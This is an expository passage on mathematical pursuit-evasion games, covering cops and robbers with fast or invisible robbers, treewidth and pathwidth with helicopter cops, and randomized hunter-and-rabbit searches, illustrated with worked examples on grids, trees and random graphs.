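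The last row of the table comes from Frieze and colleagues, who used a random graph whose nodes have about 200 neighbours each. A team of n/640,000 cops can't stand on or next to enough nodes to break this graph up, so wherever they are, more than half of all the nodes form a connected region that no cop can reach in one move. The robber stays in this region. When the cops move, the safe region changes, but the old and new regions each contain more than half the nodes, so they overlap, and he can run through the overlap into the new one. He doesn't need unlimited speed, since a large enough multiple of log n is sufficient.

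If the robber's speed stays fixed as the graph grows, the cops can always catch him with a number of cops that is a shrinking share of the nodes. Frieze and colleagues proved this without having the cops guard any paths. If a small set of nodes cuts off a large region, cops occupy all of those nodes permanently, which works at any speed because the robber can't run through a cop. The remaining graph spreads out quickly from every node. There the cops start at randomly chosen nodes, so that each place the robber might be a few moves later has a different cop close enough to reach it. A faster robber has more places to go and leaves the cops less time to get there, so the proven reduction in the number of cops gets smaller as his speed rises.

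### The square grid

The grid is a useful test because it is planar and far more regular than these specially built graphs. Let L be the number of nodes along each side, so the grid has L² nodes.

Two cops can catch an equally fast robber on a grid of any size. *The capture time of grids* (Mehrabian, 2010) gives the quickest strategy. The cops start next to each other in the same row, near the middle. They first move so that one of them is exactly diagonal to the robber, as many rows as columns away. From then on, both cops always take the same step. If the robber moves away from them, they follow in the same direction. If he moves closer along a row, they move closer along a column, and vice versa. If he waits, they take the step that leaves one of them diagonal to him again. Every turn brings them one row or column nearer to the corner behind him, and he can't get back past their row or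 column without being caught. On a 100 by 100 grid, this takes at most 99 turns.

At the other extreme, L cops can catch a robber of any speed by lining up along one edge and marching across together. Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2015), in *Catching a fast robber on the grid*, showed that a shorter line is enough if his speed R is finite. The line slides sideways to follow him, and steps forward when he is in front of its middle or when the side of the grid stops it from following him further. It needs about L × (2R − 2)/(2R − 1) cops, which is two thirds of L at speed 2 and 18/19 of L at speed 10.

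Balister and colleagues also proved that a very fast robber can escape any fixed number of cops if the grid is large enough. He divides the grid into several levels of nested cells. A cell at level k is safe if fewer than 2^k cops are inside it or near enough to enter while he crosses it. At most one small area inside a safe cell can be dangerous, so he needs only one detour to cross it. He may need further detours within the smaller cells, but the cells are built so that the detours at each higher level take up a smaller fraction of the journey, and the total delay stays bounded.

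This argument shows that catching a robber of speed 10²⁵ takes at least exp(c × log L / log log L) cops, where c is a constant. This bound grows faster than any power of log L but slower than any fixed power of L. Balister and colleagues chose the enormous speed to keep the proof simple, and they conjecture that the number of cops needed is close to L once the robber is fast enough.

Even if the robber's speed is only 2, the number of cops needed grows with L. Bounds from 2025 put this number between about L^0.03 and about L^0.999 on sufficiently large grids.

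For the lower bound, the robber runs laps of the grid and groups the cops ahead of him by distance, with each group about 700 times further away than the one before. When too many cops gather at one distance, he veers away from the larger half, which can then no longer reach him. He gives nearer groups priority, but dodging them hardly disturbs his plans for the more distant ones. Making the grid 700 times wider gives him one more distance at which to dodge and raises the number of cops he can evade by about 22 per cent.

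Like the robber, the faster man in the open plane dodges at widely separated distances, but he can always choose a smaller one. Because no distance on a grid is shorter than one edge, the robber eventually runs out of distances at which to dodge, and enough cops will catch him.

The upper bound uses a different kind of shadow. The robber's height, measured from the middle row of the grid, can change by up to two in a turn. Half his height therefore changes by at most one, so a vertical line of cops can keep its centre at half his height. In a grid 10,000 nodes high, a line of 5,050 cops positioned this way always extends at least 25 nodes above him and 25 below. The cops add a second line and close the ends to make a long, thin rectangular net. They move the net towards the robber until he is inside it, then shrink it.

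One such net takes about as many cops as a line across the whole grid. The saving comes from making large nets out of small ones. On a grid 10,000 times wider, the sides of the large net consist of square blocks. Each block needs only enough cops to trap the robber in a smaller net if he tries to cross, rather than a solid wall. About one block in 28 along the long sides can be left empty. When he gets close to an empty block, the cops move the gap elsewhere by sending replacements round the side of the net that is further from him. The gaps are too far apart for him to threaten two at once. Each time he tries to break out, he ends up in a smaller net, until he is inside a solid ring of cops.

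Each time the grid becomes 10,000 times wider, the number of cops grows only 9,900-fold. The number of cops therefore grows as the grid's width to the power log 9,900 / log 10,000, or just under 0.999. This saves only one per cent per level, so the method beats a plain line of cops only on astronomically large grids. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, the sliding line is much better, needing roughly 667 cops plus a constant.

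### When extra speed matters

The effect of doubling the robber's speed depends on the graph. One cop is still enough on a tree, and two are still enough on a ring, because the robber can't run past them. On the map of 100 towns, the number of cops needed rises from 2 to 50. On the grid, it rises from 2 to a number that grows without limit as the grid gets larger, so the theorem that three cops are enough on any planar graph already fails at speed 2.

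Speed helps the robber when it lets him skip the places where the cops could have trapped him, and when he has enough other routes. On the map of towns, one extra step takes him past the halfway point, and 99 roads lead out of every town. On a ring, he can run in only two directions however fast he is, and two cops can block both.

The robber's speed also helps him much only if he is faster than the cops. In *Accelerated Cops and Robbers*, Kinnersley and Townsend (2025) divided every edge of a graph into s shorter edges and let both sides take s steps per turn. The number of cops needed was either the same as on the original graph at speed 1 or one higher. On a large undivided grid, letting both sides take two or more steps per turn reduces the number of cops needed from two to one.

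## Bottlenecks: containing an evader of unlimited speed

If the robber's speed has no limit, the cops can only block his way. In *Graph Searching and a Min-Max Theorem for Tree-Width* (1993), Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas worked out exactly how many cops are needed to catch him when the cops travel by helicopter. That number depends only on the network's treewidth, a measure of how far the network is from being a tree.

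### Cops in helicopters

Thomas's lecture notes, *Tree-Decompositions of Graphs*, give the rules. Each cop is either standing on a node or in a helicopter, which can land on any node. The robber can run along any path that has no cop on it. The cops can see him, but he can see where each helicopter is about to land and run before it gets there. To catch him, the cops must therefore occupy every node next to his and then land one more cop on his.

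On a tree of any size, catching the robber takes two cops. The first lands on any node, which confines the robber to a single branch. The second lands on the nearest node of that branch, forcing him further along it. The first cop can then take off and land on the next node ahead. The cops keep taking turns moving ahead until the robber has nowhere left to go.

It can take more flying cops than walking ones to catch the robber, because he is warned before a flying cop lands. In a fully linked network of 100 machines, a single walking cop is next to every other machine, so she catches him on her first move. Catching him with flying cops takes 100 of them. With only 99, whenever one is about to land on him, at least one other machine is free, and he can escape to it through a direct link.

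Seymour and Thomas proved that the number of flying cops needed equals the treewidth plus one. A tree with at least one edge therefore has treewidth 1, and the fully linked network has treewidth 99.

### Turning a map into a plan

A tree decomposition sorts the nodes of a graph into overlapping groups, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. It must satisfy three conditions:

- Every node is in at least one bag.
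- The two ends of every edge are together in at least one bag.
- The bags that contain any given node form a connected part of the tree.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. One is subtracted so that trees have treewidth 1 (Harvey and Wood, 2013, *Parameters Tied to Treewidth*).

For a ring of six nodes, numbered 1 to 6, one decomposition is a line of four bags:

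{1, 2, 3} – {1, 3, 4} – {1, 4, 5} – {1, 5, 6}

The nodes that two neighbouring bags share always form a barrier. Here the first two bags share nodes 1 and 3, which separate node 2 from nodes 4, 5 and 6. Suppose an edge crossed from one side to the other without touching a shared node. Some bag on one side of the tree would contain both its ends. The end from the other side would then appear in bags on both sides, so by the third condition it would also be in both neighbouring bags. That would make it a shared node, which contradicts the assumption.

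The cops can use these barriers to close in:

1. They land on every node of one bag. Unless they have caught the robber, he is now in a region that lies entirely beyond one of the neighbouring bags.
2. The cops on the nodes shared with that neighbouring bag stay where they are, and the others take off. The robber still can't get past the shared nodes.
3. The free cops land on the remaining nodes of the neighbouring bag, and the robber has to retreat into a smaller region further along the tree.
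4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until he has nowhere left to go.

On the ring, the cops start on nodes 1, 2 and 3. The cop on node 2 flies to node 4, and then the cop on node 3 flies to node 5. This traps the robber on node 6, and the cop on node 4 lands on him. The plan never uses more cops than there are nodes in the largest bag.

### A hundred machines in ten clusters

The 100 machines could instead be arranged in ten clusters of ten. Within each cluster, every machine has a direct link to every other, and single links join the clusters into a tree. Each cluster can be a bag of ten nodes, and each link between clusters a bag of two, so ten cops are enough.

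The cops first fill one cluster, which confines the robber beyond one of the links leading out of it. The cop at the near end of that link stays while another lands at the far end. Once the far end is occupied, the near end no longer needs a guard, so the other nine cops can fill the rest of the next cluster. Nine cops in total would not be enough, because the robber could stay in one cluster and always find a free machine there.

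The robber is as fast as before and has just as many machines to hide in, but the number of cops needed has fallen from 100 to 10. Adding more clusters to the tree doesn't change that number, so ten cops would still be enough for a million machines arranged this way.

The clusters can have somewhat more links between them. Suppose nine machines in one cluster each had a link to a different machine in the next. Nine cops could guard the near ends while the tenth landed at the far end of one link. This would free the cop at that link's near end to cross another link, and so on. A tenth such link would raise the number of cops needed to 11.

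Harvey and Wood survey results that relate treewidth to the size of a network's bottlenecks. For any group of nodes, some minimum number of nodes must be removed from the network so that no remaining piece contains more than two thirds of what is left of the group. If k is the largest such minimum for any group, the number of flying cops needed is at least k and at most about 3k. The worst group matters because a single bottleneck in the middle of the network may not help much. Suppose a network has two groups of 50 machines, with every machine linked to all the others in its group and a single link between the groups. Removing one machine can separate the groups, but searching either group still takes 50 cops.

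### The robber's counter-plan

A haven against k cops is a plan for the robber. It assigns a refuge to every set of at most k nodes that the cops might occupy, and the refuge is one of the connected regions those nodes leave open. *Tangle-tree duality* (2017) recounts that Neil Robertson and Seymour had hoped to describe networks of high treewidth by a rule of this kind, but first had to find a way to make its choices consistent. Seymour and Thomas found that it works to require any two refuges to touch, meaning that they share a node or an edge joins them.

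Suppose the cops occupy a set of nodes X and are about to occupy a set Y. The robber is in the refuge for X and needs to reach the refuge for Y before the helicopters land. Until then, the only cops on the ground are on nodes in both X and Y. Neither refuge contains any of those nodes, so he can run straight from one refuge into the other.

On a 10 by 10 grid, a robber of unlimited speed can evade ten cops. To show this, Harvey and Wood separate the bottom row and the rest of the right-hand column from the remaining 9 by 9 grid. A cross is one full row and one full column of that smaller grid. Any two crosses meet, every cross touches both the bottom row and the right-hand column, and the bottom row and right-hand column touch each other. Blocking every cross takes at least nine cops, because eight would leave some row and some column of the smaller grid empty. The tenth cop can't block both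 the bottom row and the right-hand column. So there is always a cross, row or column free of cops, and the robber always has a clear path to it.

Eleven cops are enough for a ten-by-ten grid. Ten of them fill a row, and the eleventh lands on the first node of the next row. The cop directly behind her can then fly to the second node of the new row, which frees the cop behind that node, and so on. In general, a grid with k nodes along each side takes k + 1 flying cops.

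### Why one side always has a plan

A decomposition into bags of at most k nodes and a haven against k cops can't both exist, because the decomposition guarantees that k cops win and the haven guarantees that the robber escapes. Proving that one of them always exists is harder. *A simple proof of the tree-width duality theorem* (Mazoit, 2013) does this with unfinished decompositions, in which bags at the ends of branches may have more than k nodes. Each oversized bag contains an open region that the cops can't yet search by following the decomposition.

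If no finished decomposition exists, every unfinished one has at least one open region. Mazoit chooses a collection of these regions that is as small as possible while meeting two conditions. It includes an open region from every unfinished decomposition, and if it includes one open region, it also includes every open region that contains it.

Suppose two of the smallest regions in the collection, A and B, did not touch. Because every region in the collection is needed, some decomposition has A as its only region in the collection, and another has B. Mazoit shows how to glue these two decompositions together so that A and B disappear and no other open region grows. The new decomposition would have no region in the collection, which contradicts how the collection was chosen. So the regions all touch each other, and the connected ones give the robber his haven.

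### Never giving up ground

The cops' plan from a tree decomposition is monotone, meaning they never lose ground they have cleared. Letting the robber back into a cleared area for a while would free some cops for use elsewhere, but against a robber of unlimited speed it never reduces the number of cops needed. If k cops can win by any strategy, there is no haven against k cops, so there is a decomposition into bags of at most k nodes, and following it gives k cops a monotone strategy. LaPaugh proved a similar theorem for a robber the cops can't see, with pathwidth in place of treewidth.

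Monotone strategies are also easier to check because, as Adler and Fluck (2024) point out in *Monotonicity of the cops and robber game for bounded depth treewidth*, they give a certificate of reasonable size that the cops can win. Adler and Fluck also showed how to turn any winning strategy into a monotone one without using havens, and proved that this conversion works even when the number of landings is limited. On a line of 100 nodes, two cops have to advance node by node from the middle, which can take 51 landings, while three cops can halve the robber's stretch of the line each time and need only seven.

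### When a speed limit changes the best strategy

If the robber has a top speed, the cops may need to return to nodes they have left. *Fast and Furious* (Fluck and Philipps, 2025) keeps the helicopters but limits how many edges the robber can cross each time the cops move. For every such limit, it gives networks on which three cops can win, but the number needed grows without bound if the cops may never return to a node.

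When the limit is one edge, the network is a tree with extra paths from each node back to every node above it. Each of these return paths has one node in the middle. The cops land on the robber's node and the node above it, which forces him either further down the tree or onto a return path. At the bottom of the tree, a return path is his only way out. He has to stop in the middle of it, which gives two cops time to land at its ends while a third gets ready to catch him.

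Three cops are enough because they can leave the upper levels of the tree unguarded and fly back when the robber heads that way. If they can't return to a node, they have to leave a cop on every level, so a tree with n levels takes n cops even though the robber's speed is limited. A robber of unlimited speed would also force them to use at least n, because he could run the length of a return path before they got back.

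In the example, the cops return to the node in time to stop the robber from regaining it. Fluck and Philipps also studied whether letting him regain ground can help the cops, in a version where he moves only when a cop is about to land on him. For every speed limit of at least four edges, they found networks on which fewer cops are needed if he can regain ground, although the reduction is bounded for a given speed and number of cops.

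Letting the robber regain ground helps the cops when a node is an important crossing but a poor hiding place. They can let a slow robber step onto the node and catch him before he gets past it, but a robber of unlimited speed who can reach a node can also get past it. Fluck and Philipps left open whether this tactic ever reduces the number of cops needed when the robber has a speed limit but may move every round.

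### Cops on foot

*Catching an Infinitely Fast Robber on a Grid* (Kinnersley and Townsend, 2021) uses a result by Alon and Mehrabian that catching the robber never takes more walking cops than flying ones. The cops on the shared nodes can hold the barrier while the others walk to the next bag. It may even take far fewer walking cops, because the robber can't react in the middle of their move.

| Network of 100 nodes | Flying cops | Walking cops, robber of unlimited speed |
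|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 | 1 |
| Ring | 3 | 2 |
| Ten clusters of ten, in a tree | 10 | 1 |
| 10 by 10 grid | 11 | 9 or 10 |
| Fully linked | 100 | 1 |

In the clustered network, one walking cop can move from cluster to cluster towards the robber. The robber can't get past the machine where she stands, and if he stops in her cluster, she reaches him in one step. The two numbers can therefore differ greatly, but *Cops and Robber Game with a Fast Robber on Interval, Chordal, and Planar Graphs* (2010) shows that on planar graphs they stay within a constant factor of each other.

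Kinnersley and Townsend found almost exactly how many walking cops are needed to catch the robber on a square grid. With n nodes along each side, the number is n − 1 if n is odd and at least 3, and either n − 1 or n if n is even and at least 4. On a 9 by 9 grid, eight cops start in pairs on every second node of a diagonal. If the robber is on one side of the diagonal, the pairs split up to form an unbroken diagonal line on that side, then sweep towards the corner. If he is on the diagonal, the nearest cops surround him.

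A cubic grid with 101 nodes along each edge has just over a million nodes. Sweeping it with a flat layer would take 10,201 cops, but Kinnersley and Townsend's strategy uses about a quarter fewer by sweeping with a tilted slice. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 100, the slice contains every node whose coordinates add up to 150. Each edge changes this sum by one, so the robber can't cross the slice without landing on one of its nodes. The slice has 7,651 nodes, and 51 more cops are enough to move it forward one step at a time. For a grid with n nodes along each edge, this strategy takes about 0.75n² cops when n is large, and Kinnersley and Townsend proved that the robber can escape from 0.7172n² cops.

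### Networks without bottlenecks

On a grid, the number of cops needed grows more slowly than the number of nodes. This isn't true of expanders, which are networks with no large-scale bottlenecks. Any group of up to half an expander's nodes has many edges leading out of it, in proportion to the group's size. In *Cops and Robber Game with a Fast Robber on Expander Graphs*, Mehrabian (2011) proved that if each node of an expander has only a limited number of neighbours, the number of cops on foot needed to catch a robber of unlimited speed is proportional to the number of nodes.

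In a random regular graph, every node has the same number of neighbours, chosen at random. Such graphs are almost always expanders. Suppose each of n nodes has six neighbours. A walking cop threatens at most seven nodes, her own and those next to it, and at most 30 edges lead out from these seven. So m cops threaten at most 7m nodes, with at most 30m edges leading to the rest of the network.

As on Frieze and colleagues' random graph, the robber can escape if more than half of all the nodes always form a connected region that no cop can reach in one move. To prevent this, the cops have to break the unthreatened nodes into pieces that each contain at most half the network. In a large random graph of this kind, each piece almost certainly has at least about 0.96 outgoing edges per node, and all of these edges lead to threatened nodes. This gives

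30m ≥ 0.96 × (n − 7m)

and therefore m is at least about n/38. For a million nodes, this is about 26,000 cops. Mehrabian's upper bound is about 421,000, which is enough to put a cop on or next to every node.

The random network would also require at least 26,000 flying cops, since a network never requires fewer flying cops than walking ones. A network of a million machines arranged in a tree of ten-machine clusters requires only ten flying cops, even though it has about 4.6 million links and the random network has only 3 million.

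## Information: who can see whom

The flying cops in Seymour and Thomas's game watch which way the robber runs and close in on him there. Cops who can't see him have to search everywhere and stop him from returning to places they have already searched. Bašić, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is not believing in limited visibility cops and robbers*, trace early work on this problem to an article in a cave explorers' journal. How many extra cops are needed when they can't see the robber depends on how the network branches and on how much he knows about their next moves.

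### A robber who spreads like a gas

If flying cops can never see a robber of unlimited speed, they learn nothing until they catch him, so they may as well plan all their moves in advance. The plan is certain to work only if it catches him whatever route he takes, even if he knows the plan. The cops can therefore treat the robber as a gas that starts in every node without a cop and instantly spreads along any path that no cop blocks. They win when no gas is left.

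As in the cleaning task of Chiarelli and colleagues, a plan that clears the gas also catches any number of robbers, even if they copy themselves.

A tree decomposition whose bags form a single line, like the one for the ring of six nodes, is a path decomposition. Blind cops can follow it because it has no branches to choose between. The pathwidth of a network is one less than the size of the largest bag in the path decomposition that keeps that bag as small as possible. Kirousis and Papadimitriou proved in 1985 that the number of blind flying cops needed is the pathwidth plus one, just as cops who can see need the treewidth plus one.

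### Giving up cleared ground

Cops who follow a path decomposition never let gas back into a place they have cleared. Andrea LaPaugh proved that letting it back in temporarily never reduces the number of cops needed. The same is true when the cops can see the robber.

Bienstock and Seymour gave a later proof based on the edges the cops have cleared. The border of a cleared area is the set of nodes where clear edges meet edges with gas in them, and the cops have to stand on all of them. Suppose the cleared area changes from X to Y in one step, and some of X is lost. We can repair the plan by replacing Y with everything that is in X or Y, or by replacing X with only the part that X and Y share. The borders of the two replacements never have more nodes in total than the borders of X and Y. So either the first repair shortens a border, or the second makes a cleared area smaller without lengthening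 its border.

Some winning plan for k cops has the shortest borders in total and, among plans tied on that measure, the smallest cleared areas. Neither repair can improve this plan, so cops who follow it never lose an area they have cleared.

LaPaugh's theorem depends on the robber's unlimited speed. Bernshteyn and Lee (2021), in *Searching for an Intruder on Graphs and Their Subdivisions*, studied an unseen intruder who moves at most one step per turn, while the searcher inspects any k nodes. If the searcher must never let the intruder back into cleared nodes, k has to be the pathwidth plus one, but otherwise a much smaller k can be enough. With three inspections per turn, the searcher can clear a corridor at two nodes per turn. If she leaves, the intruder can move back into it at only one node per turn, so she can clear a long corridor, search another part of the network and return before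 the intruder could have crossed it. Bernshteyn and Lee proved that three inspections per turn are enough on any tree, whatever its pathwidth, once its edges have been suitably lengthened.

Walking cops can use the same delay. *Capturing an Invisible Robber using Separators* (2025) describes earlier work that found networks of arbitrarily high pathwidth on which two walking cops can catch an equally fast robber they cannot see.

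The searcher needs even fewer inspections per turn if the evader can't stay still. In the game of *How to Hunt an Invisible Rabbit on a Graph* (2015), each hunter shoots at one node per turn, and a surviving rabbit must then move to a neighbouring node. With five bushes in a row, one hunter can win by shooting at bushes 2, 3, 4, 2, 3 and 4. The first three shots hit any rabbit that started at bush 2 or 4. A rabbit that started at an odd-numbered bush has moved three times by then, so it is at bush 2 or 4 when the second round of shots begins. If the rabbit could stay still, two hunters would be needed to be sure of hitting it. On a 10 by 10 grid, the forced move reduces the number of hunters needed from 11 to six.

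Giving up ground can greatly reduce the number of hunters needed in this game. *Further results on the Hunters and Rabbit game through monotonicity* (Dissaux, Fioravantes and colleagues, 2023) shows that two hunters can win on some trees, but only by letting the rabbit back into places they have cleared. If they can't do this, the number needed can be as large as one likes. But plans that give up ground can be hard to find and check. *PSPACE-completeness of the Hunters and Rabbit game* (2026) proves that deciding whether k hunters are enough is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

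### The price of losing sight

On many networks, flying cops do just as well without seeing the robber. Eleven of them can sweep a 10 by 10 grid row by row without knowing where the robber is. Seeing the robber helps when the network branches, because the cops can then tell which branches to ignore.

| Network | Flying cops who can see | Blind flying cops |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 100 nodes | 3 | 3 |
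| 10 by 10 grid | 11 | 11 |
| Fully linked network of 100 nodes | 100 | 100 |
| Complete binary tree of 127 nodes | 2 | 4 |
| Complete binary tree of 1,048,575 nodes | 2 | 11 |

In a complete binary tree, every node above the bottom level has two nodes below it. Cops who can't see the robber need an extra cop at places where three branches meet. Suppose each branch takes k cops to clear on its own. With only k cops in total, all of them must be in the same branch at some point while they clear it. When they are all in the second branch they clear, nobody is left to stop the robber from moving from the third branch into the first. By LaPaugh's theorem, giving up the first branch and clearing it again later doesn't help. One more cop solves the problem by standing where the branches meet while the others clear them in turn.

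Adding two levels to a complete binary tree creates such a meeting point just below the top. Two of its branches are copies of the old tree, and the third leads up through the top node to another copy. Every two added levels therefore require one more blind cop, while two cops who can see are enough for a tree of any size.

Blindness never raises the number of flying cops needed by much more than this. If a network has n nodes and treewidth t, one of the bags in its best tree decomposition splits it into pieces that each contain at most half the nodes. At most t + 1 blind cops are needed to occupy that bag while others clear the pieces one at a time, splitting each piece in the same way. Each split at least halves the size of the pieces, so the cops hold at most about log₂ n bags at once, which takes at most about (t + 1) × log₂ n cops.

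For a million machines arranged in a tree of ten-machine clusters, this argument shows that at most 200 blind cops are needed, compared with ten who can see. A random network of a million machines with six links each takes at least 26,000 cops even if they can see. A good layout can therefore reduce the number of cops needed much more than sight can. Some layouts also keep the pathwidth low regardless of the network's size. Baste, De Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A polynomial bound on the pathwidth of graphs*, proved that if k shortest paths together include every edge of a network, its pathwidth is at most a constant times k⁴. When k is three or less, the pathwidth is at most k, so four blind flying cops can always search a network whose edges all lie on three shortest paths.

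Walking cops can lose far more when they can't see the robber. In a fully linked network of 100 machines, one walking cop who sees the robber catches him on her first move. Tošić showed that catching him blind takes half as many cops as there are machines. Fifty cops start on 50 machines and all step to the other 50, one of which must hold the robber. With 49 cops, two machines remain unsearched after the first move, and from those two the robber could go to any machine without a cop. The cops then have 51 machines to search, as they did at the start, and this repeats every turn.

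The problem comes from each node having many links, so it also arises in networks that aren't fully linked. Tang proved that the number of blind walking cops needed is always more than half the number of neighbours of the least-connected node. For example, a network where every machine has at least 1,000 neighbours needs more than 500 blind cops.

### Seeing a few steps ahead

Partial sight can remove much of this disadvantage. On the fully linked network, a cop who can see one step away sees every node. On trees, seeing farther helps more gradually. Clarke and colleagues proved that the smallest tree on which a robber can evade one cop who sees ℓ steps has three arms of 2ℓ + 2 nodes each, joined at a central node. This tree has seven nodes if the cop is blind, 13 if the cop sees one step and 67 if the cop sees ten. For the robber to evade one more cop, the tree needs three separate parts,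 with long enough paths between them, and the robber must be able to evade the existing team in each part. Each additional cop therefore makes the smallest tree on which the robber can escape at least three times larger.

Cops with limited sight must find the robber before they can catch him. Clarke and colleagues showed how cops who can see at least two steps away can catch him once they have found him. The cop who spots the robber follows the positions he occupied one turn earlier, which keeps her close enough to see where he has just been. The others use her reports to chase his previous position as if they could see it themselves. When one of them reaches it, she is next to the robber and takes over as the lookout. One more cop than it takes to catch a fully visible robber is therefore enough, provided the team is large enough to find him.

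Either stage, seeing the robber or catching him, can be the one that requires many cops. On the 1,986-node graph of a projective plane, where each node has 32 neighbours, catching the robber takes 32 cops even when they can all see him. No two nodes are more than three steps apart, so a single cop who sees three steps always knows where the robber is. If the cops see only one step, a theorem of Bašić and colleagues implies that spotting him takes at least 32. Bašić and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed range of sight, the number of cops needed to catch the robber can exceed the number needed to see him by an arbitrarily large amount.

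### Keeping the next move secret

All these guarantees hold even if the robber knows the cops' future moves. Bašić and colleagues use a ring of five nodes to show how much that knowledge can help him. Suppose a cop who can see only adjacent nodes is on node 1 and doesn't see the robber, so he must be on node 3 or 4. If she steps to node 2 and still doesn't see him, she knows he is on node 4, but he can then stay there or move to node 5. Both nodes are two steps from her, in opposite directions, and she doesn't know which one he is on. A robber who foresees her moves can always be on the side she turns away from. If she instead chooses her direction each turn by a coin toss he can't predict, she has an even chance of seeing him every time, and her chance of failing ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand.

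Randomness can also replace sight when the cops want to catch the robber. Suppose he always sees them but can't predict their random moves. Bašić and colleagues state that catching him eventually, with probability one, then takes as many cops as it would if they could see everything. This is because blind cops moving at random have some chance of making the same moves as sighted cops following a winning strategy. If they fail, they can try again, and the chance that they fail forever is zero.

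The price is time. In the fully linked network of 100 machines, suppose k blind cops move each turn to k different machines chosen at random from those without a cop. The robber is on one of these 100 − k machines, so the average hunt lasts (100 − k)/k turns:

- 50 cops take one turn.
- 10 cops take nine turns on average.
- One cop takes 99 turns on average.

If the robber knows in advance where the cops will go, any team of fewer than 50 can fail for ever.

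### The hunter and the rabbit

If the evader is also blind, one slow pursuer can catch an evader of unlimited speed and reach. Adler, Räcke and colleagues (2002), in *Randomized Pursuit-Evasion in Graphs*, studied a hunter who moves at most one step per round and a rabbit that can jump to any node. Both know the network, but neither sees the other until they meet. For any connected network with n nodes, let D be its diameter, the largest number of steps between any two nodes. Adler and colleagues proved that the hunter has a random strategy for which

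average number of rounds until capture ≤ c × n × log D

whatever the rabbit does, where c is a constant that is the same for every network. They also proved that, against a rabbit that can jump anywhere, no hunter can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

The average in the theorem is over the hunter's random choices, so she doesn't need the rabbit to play badly, unlike the drunk robber's pursuer. The rabbit may know her exact method for making these choices, as long as it doesn't learn the results.

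The strategy is easiest to see on a ring. *Hunter, Cauchy Rabbit, and Optimal Kakeya Sets* (Babichenko, Peres and colleagues, 2012) gives a version in which the hunter chooses a random starting node and a random speed between zero and one node per round. She walks round the ring at that speed for n rounds. If she hasn't caught the rabbit, she spends up to n more rounds walking to a new random starting node, then tries again with a new speed.

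To see why this works, imagine that each attempt continues after the first meeting, and count all the meetings. In every round the hunter is equally likely to be at any of the n nodes, so her chance of being where the rabbit is equals 1/n. Over n rounds, the average number of meetings is therefore exactly one. This could still mean many meetings on rare occasions and usually none, but her random speed limits how closely the meetings can bunch together. To meet the rabbit again j rounds later, she must have a speed that matches its average speed in between to within about 1/j. The chance of this is at most a constant times 1/j. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/n gives about log n, and it follows that

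chance of at least one meeting ≥ (average number of meetings)² / (average of its square) ≥ a constant / log n

Each attempt takes at most 2n rounds and succeeds with probability at least on the order of 1/log n, so the average hunt takes at most a constant times n log n rounds. Ignoring constants, growing the ring from a thousand nodes to a million only halves the lower bound on each attempt's chance of success.

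Randomness alone doesn't guarantee this result, because the hunter also has to randomize the right things. Babichenko and colleagues considered a hunter who starts at a random node and walks at full speed, reversing direction at random about once every n rounds. On a ring of 10,000 nodes, the rabbit's best-known reply is to take 100 single steps clockwise, jump back 200 nodes and repeat. If the hunter is walking clockwise, the gap between them changes only when the rabbit jumps, and about 1 per cent of starting positions lead to a meeting within 10,000 rounds. If she is walking anticlockwise, the rabbit's jumps let it keep pace with her. The gap then swings back and forth over a narrow range that shifts slowly, and about 3 per cent of starting positions lead to a meeting in that time. Against this reply, the hunt takes on the order of n^1.5 rounds, which is a million on this ring, compared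 with about 92,000 for n log n.

The rabbit's best strategy against every hunter is to bunch the imagined meetings together. If the rabbit is equally likely to be at any node in each round, the average stays at one meeting per n rounds, so bunching the meetings makes each hunt more likely to have none. The rabbit can do this by making mostly short jumps with an occasional very long one. Babichenko and colleagues proved that this strategy keeps any hunter's chance of success in n rounds below a constant divided by log n.

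The ring strategy also works on other networks. The hunter chooses a tree of links that reaches every node and walks round it, crossing each link once in each direction. She can treat this circular tour of 2(n − 1) steps as a ring, which gives a bound of a constant times n log n. Adler and colleagues' general strategy replaces log n with log D, which is much smaller when every node is only a few steps from every other.

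### The princess and the monster

Isaacs posed a similar problem in *Differential Games*. A monster searches a dark room for a princess. It moves at a fixed speed and catches her if she comes within a small capture radius. She can move at any speed. Both know the shape of the room, but neither can see the other.

Shmuel Gal solved the princess and monster game in the late 1970s. In his solution, the princess goes to a random place, waits there, then goes to another random place, and so on. If she moves too often, she risks running into the monster, but if she waits too long, the monster can rule out the places it has already searched. The monster divides the room into narrow strips, searches one at random, and then chooses again. When the capture radius is small, the hunt lasts on average about as long as the monster would take to sweep the whole room once.

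Walking at one metre per second, the line of 25 pursuers sweeps a walled field 100 metres on each side in 100 seconds. They are sure to catch the evader, even if they are blind and it knows their plan. A single pursuer with the same speed and capture radius of 2 metres who uses the monster's strategy needs about 2,500 seconds, or 42 minutes, on average. The total distance walked is the same on average, but the lone pursuer is not certain to succeed by any given time. After two hours, there is still about a 6 per cent chance that she has not caught the evader.

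### What the evader may learn

The hunter's advantage disappears if the rabbit can see her. *The hunter and the rabbit* (2013) notes that the game then becomes trivial, because a rabbit that can jump anywhere can always land more than one step away from her. Even if she hides her next move, the rabbit can tell from her current position which nodes are safe.

*Randomized Pursuit-Evasion with Local Visibility* shows that two hunters are enough to catch, with high probability, a rabbit that can see them only on neighbouring nodes. If the goal is only to find the evader, one pursuer can be enough. *Randomized Pursuit–Evasion in a Polygonal Environment* shows this for a room with straight walls and no pillars. The pursuer can bring the evader into view even if it is faster than she is by any factor and always knows where she is, provided it can't predict her random choices. No fixed plan lets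 one pursuer do this in every such room.

Renault (2025), in *The hunter-rabbit game with random rabbit graph*, proved that the same bounds also hold, up to constant factors, when a hunter who can catch from a greater distance chases a fixed number of rabbits whose possible jumps are limited by a random graph.

Randomizing the pursuers' moves doesn't help against an evader that copies itself along every open route, because there are already copies on whichever routes the pursuers leave open. If the copies spread at unlimited speed, clearing them still takes as many flying cops as the pathwidth plus one, even if the evader never learns a move in advance.

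## Barriers built ahead of the evader

Cops and lions guard a place only while they stand there, but a defender who builds permanent barriers keeps the benefit of every earlier move and can start building far ahead of the evader. In John Conway's angel problem, this lets a defender who blocks one square per turn trap an evader that takes almost two steps per turn. An evader that takes two full steps per turn can escape, and barriers are much less effective against an evader that spreads.

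### One square per turn

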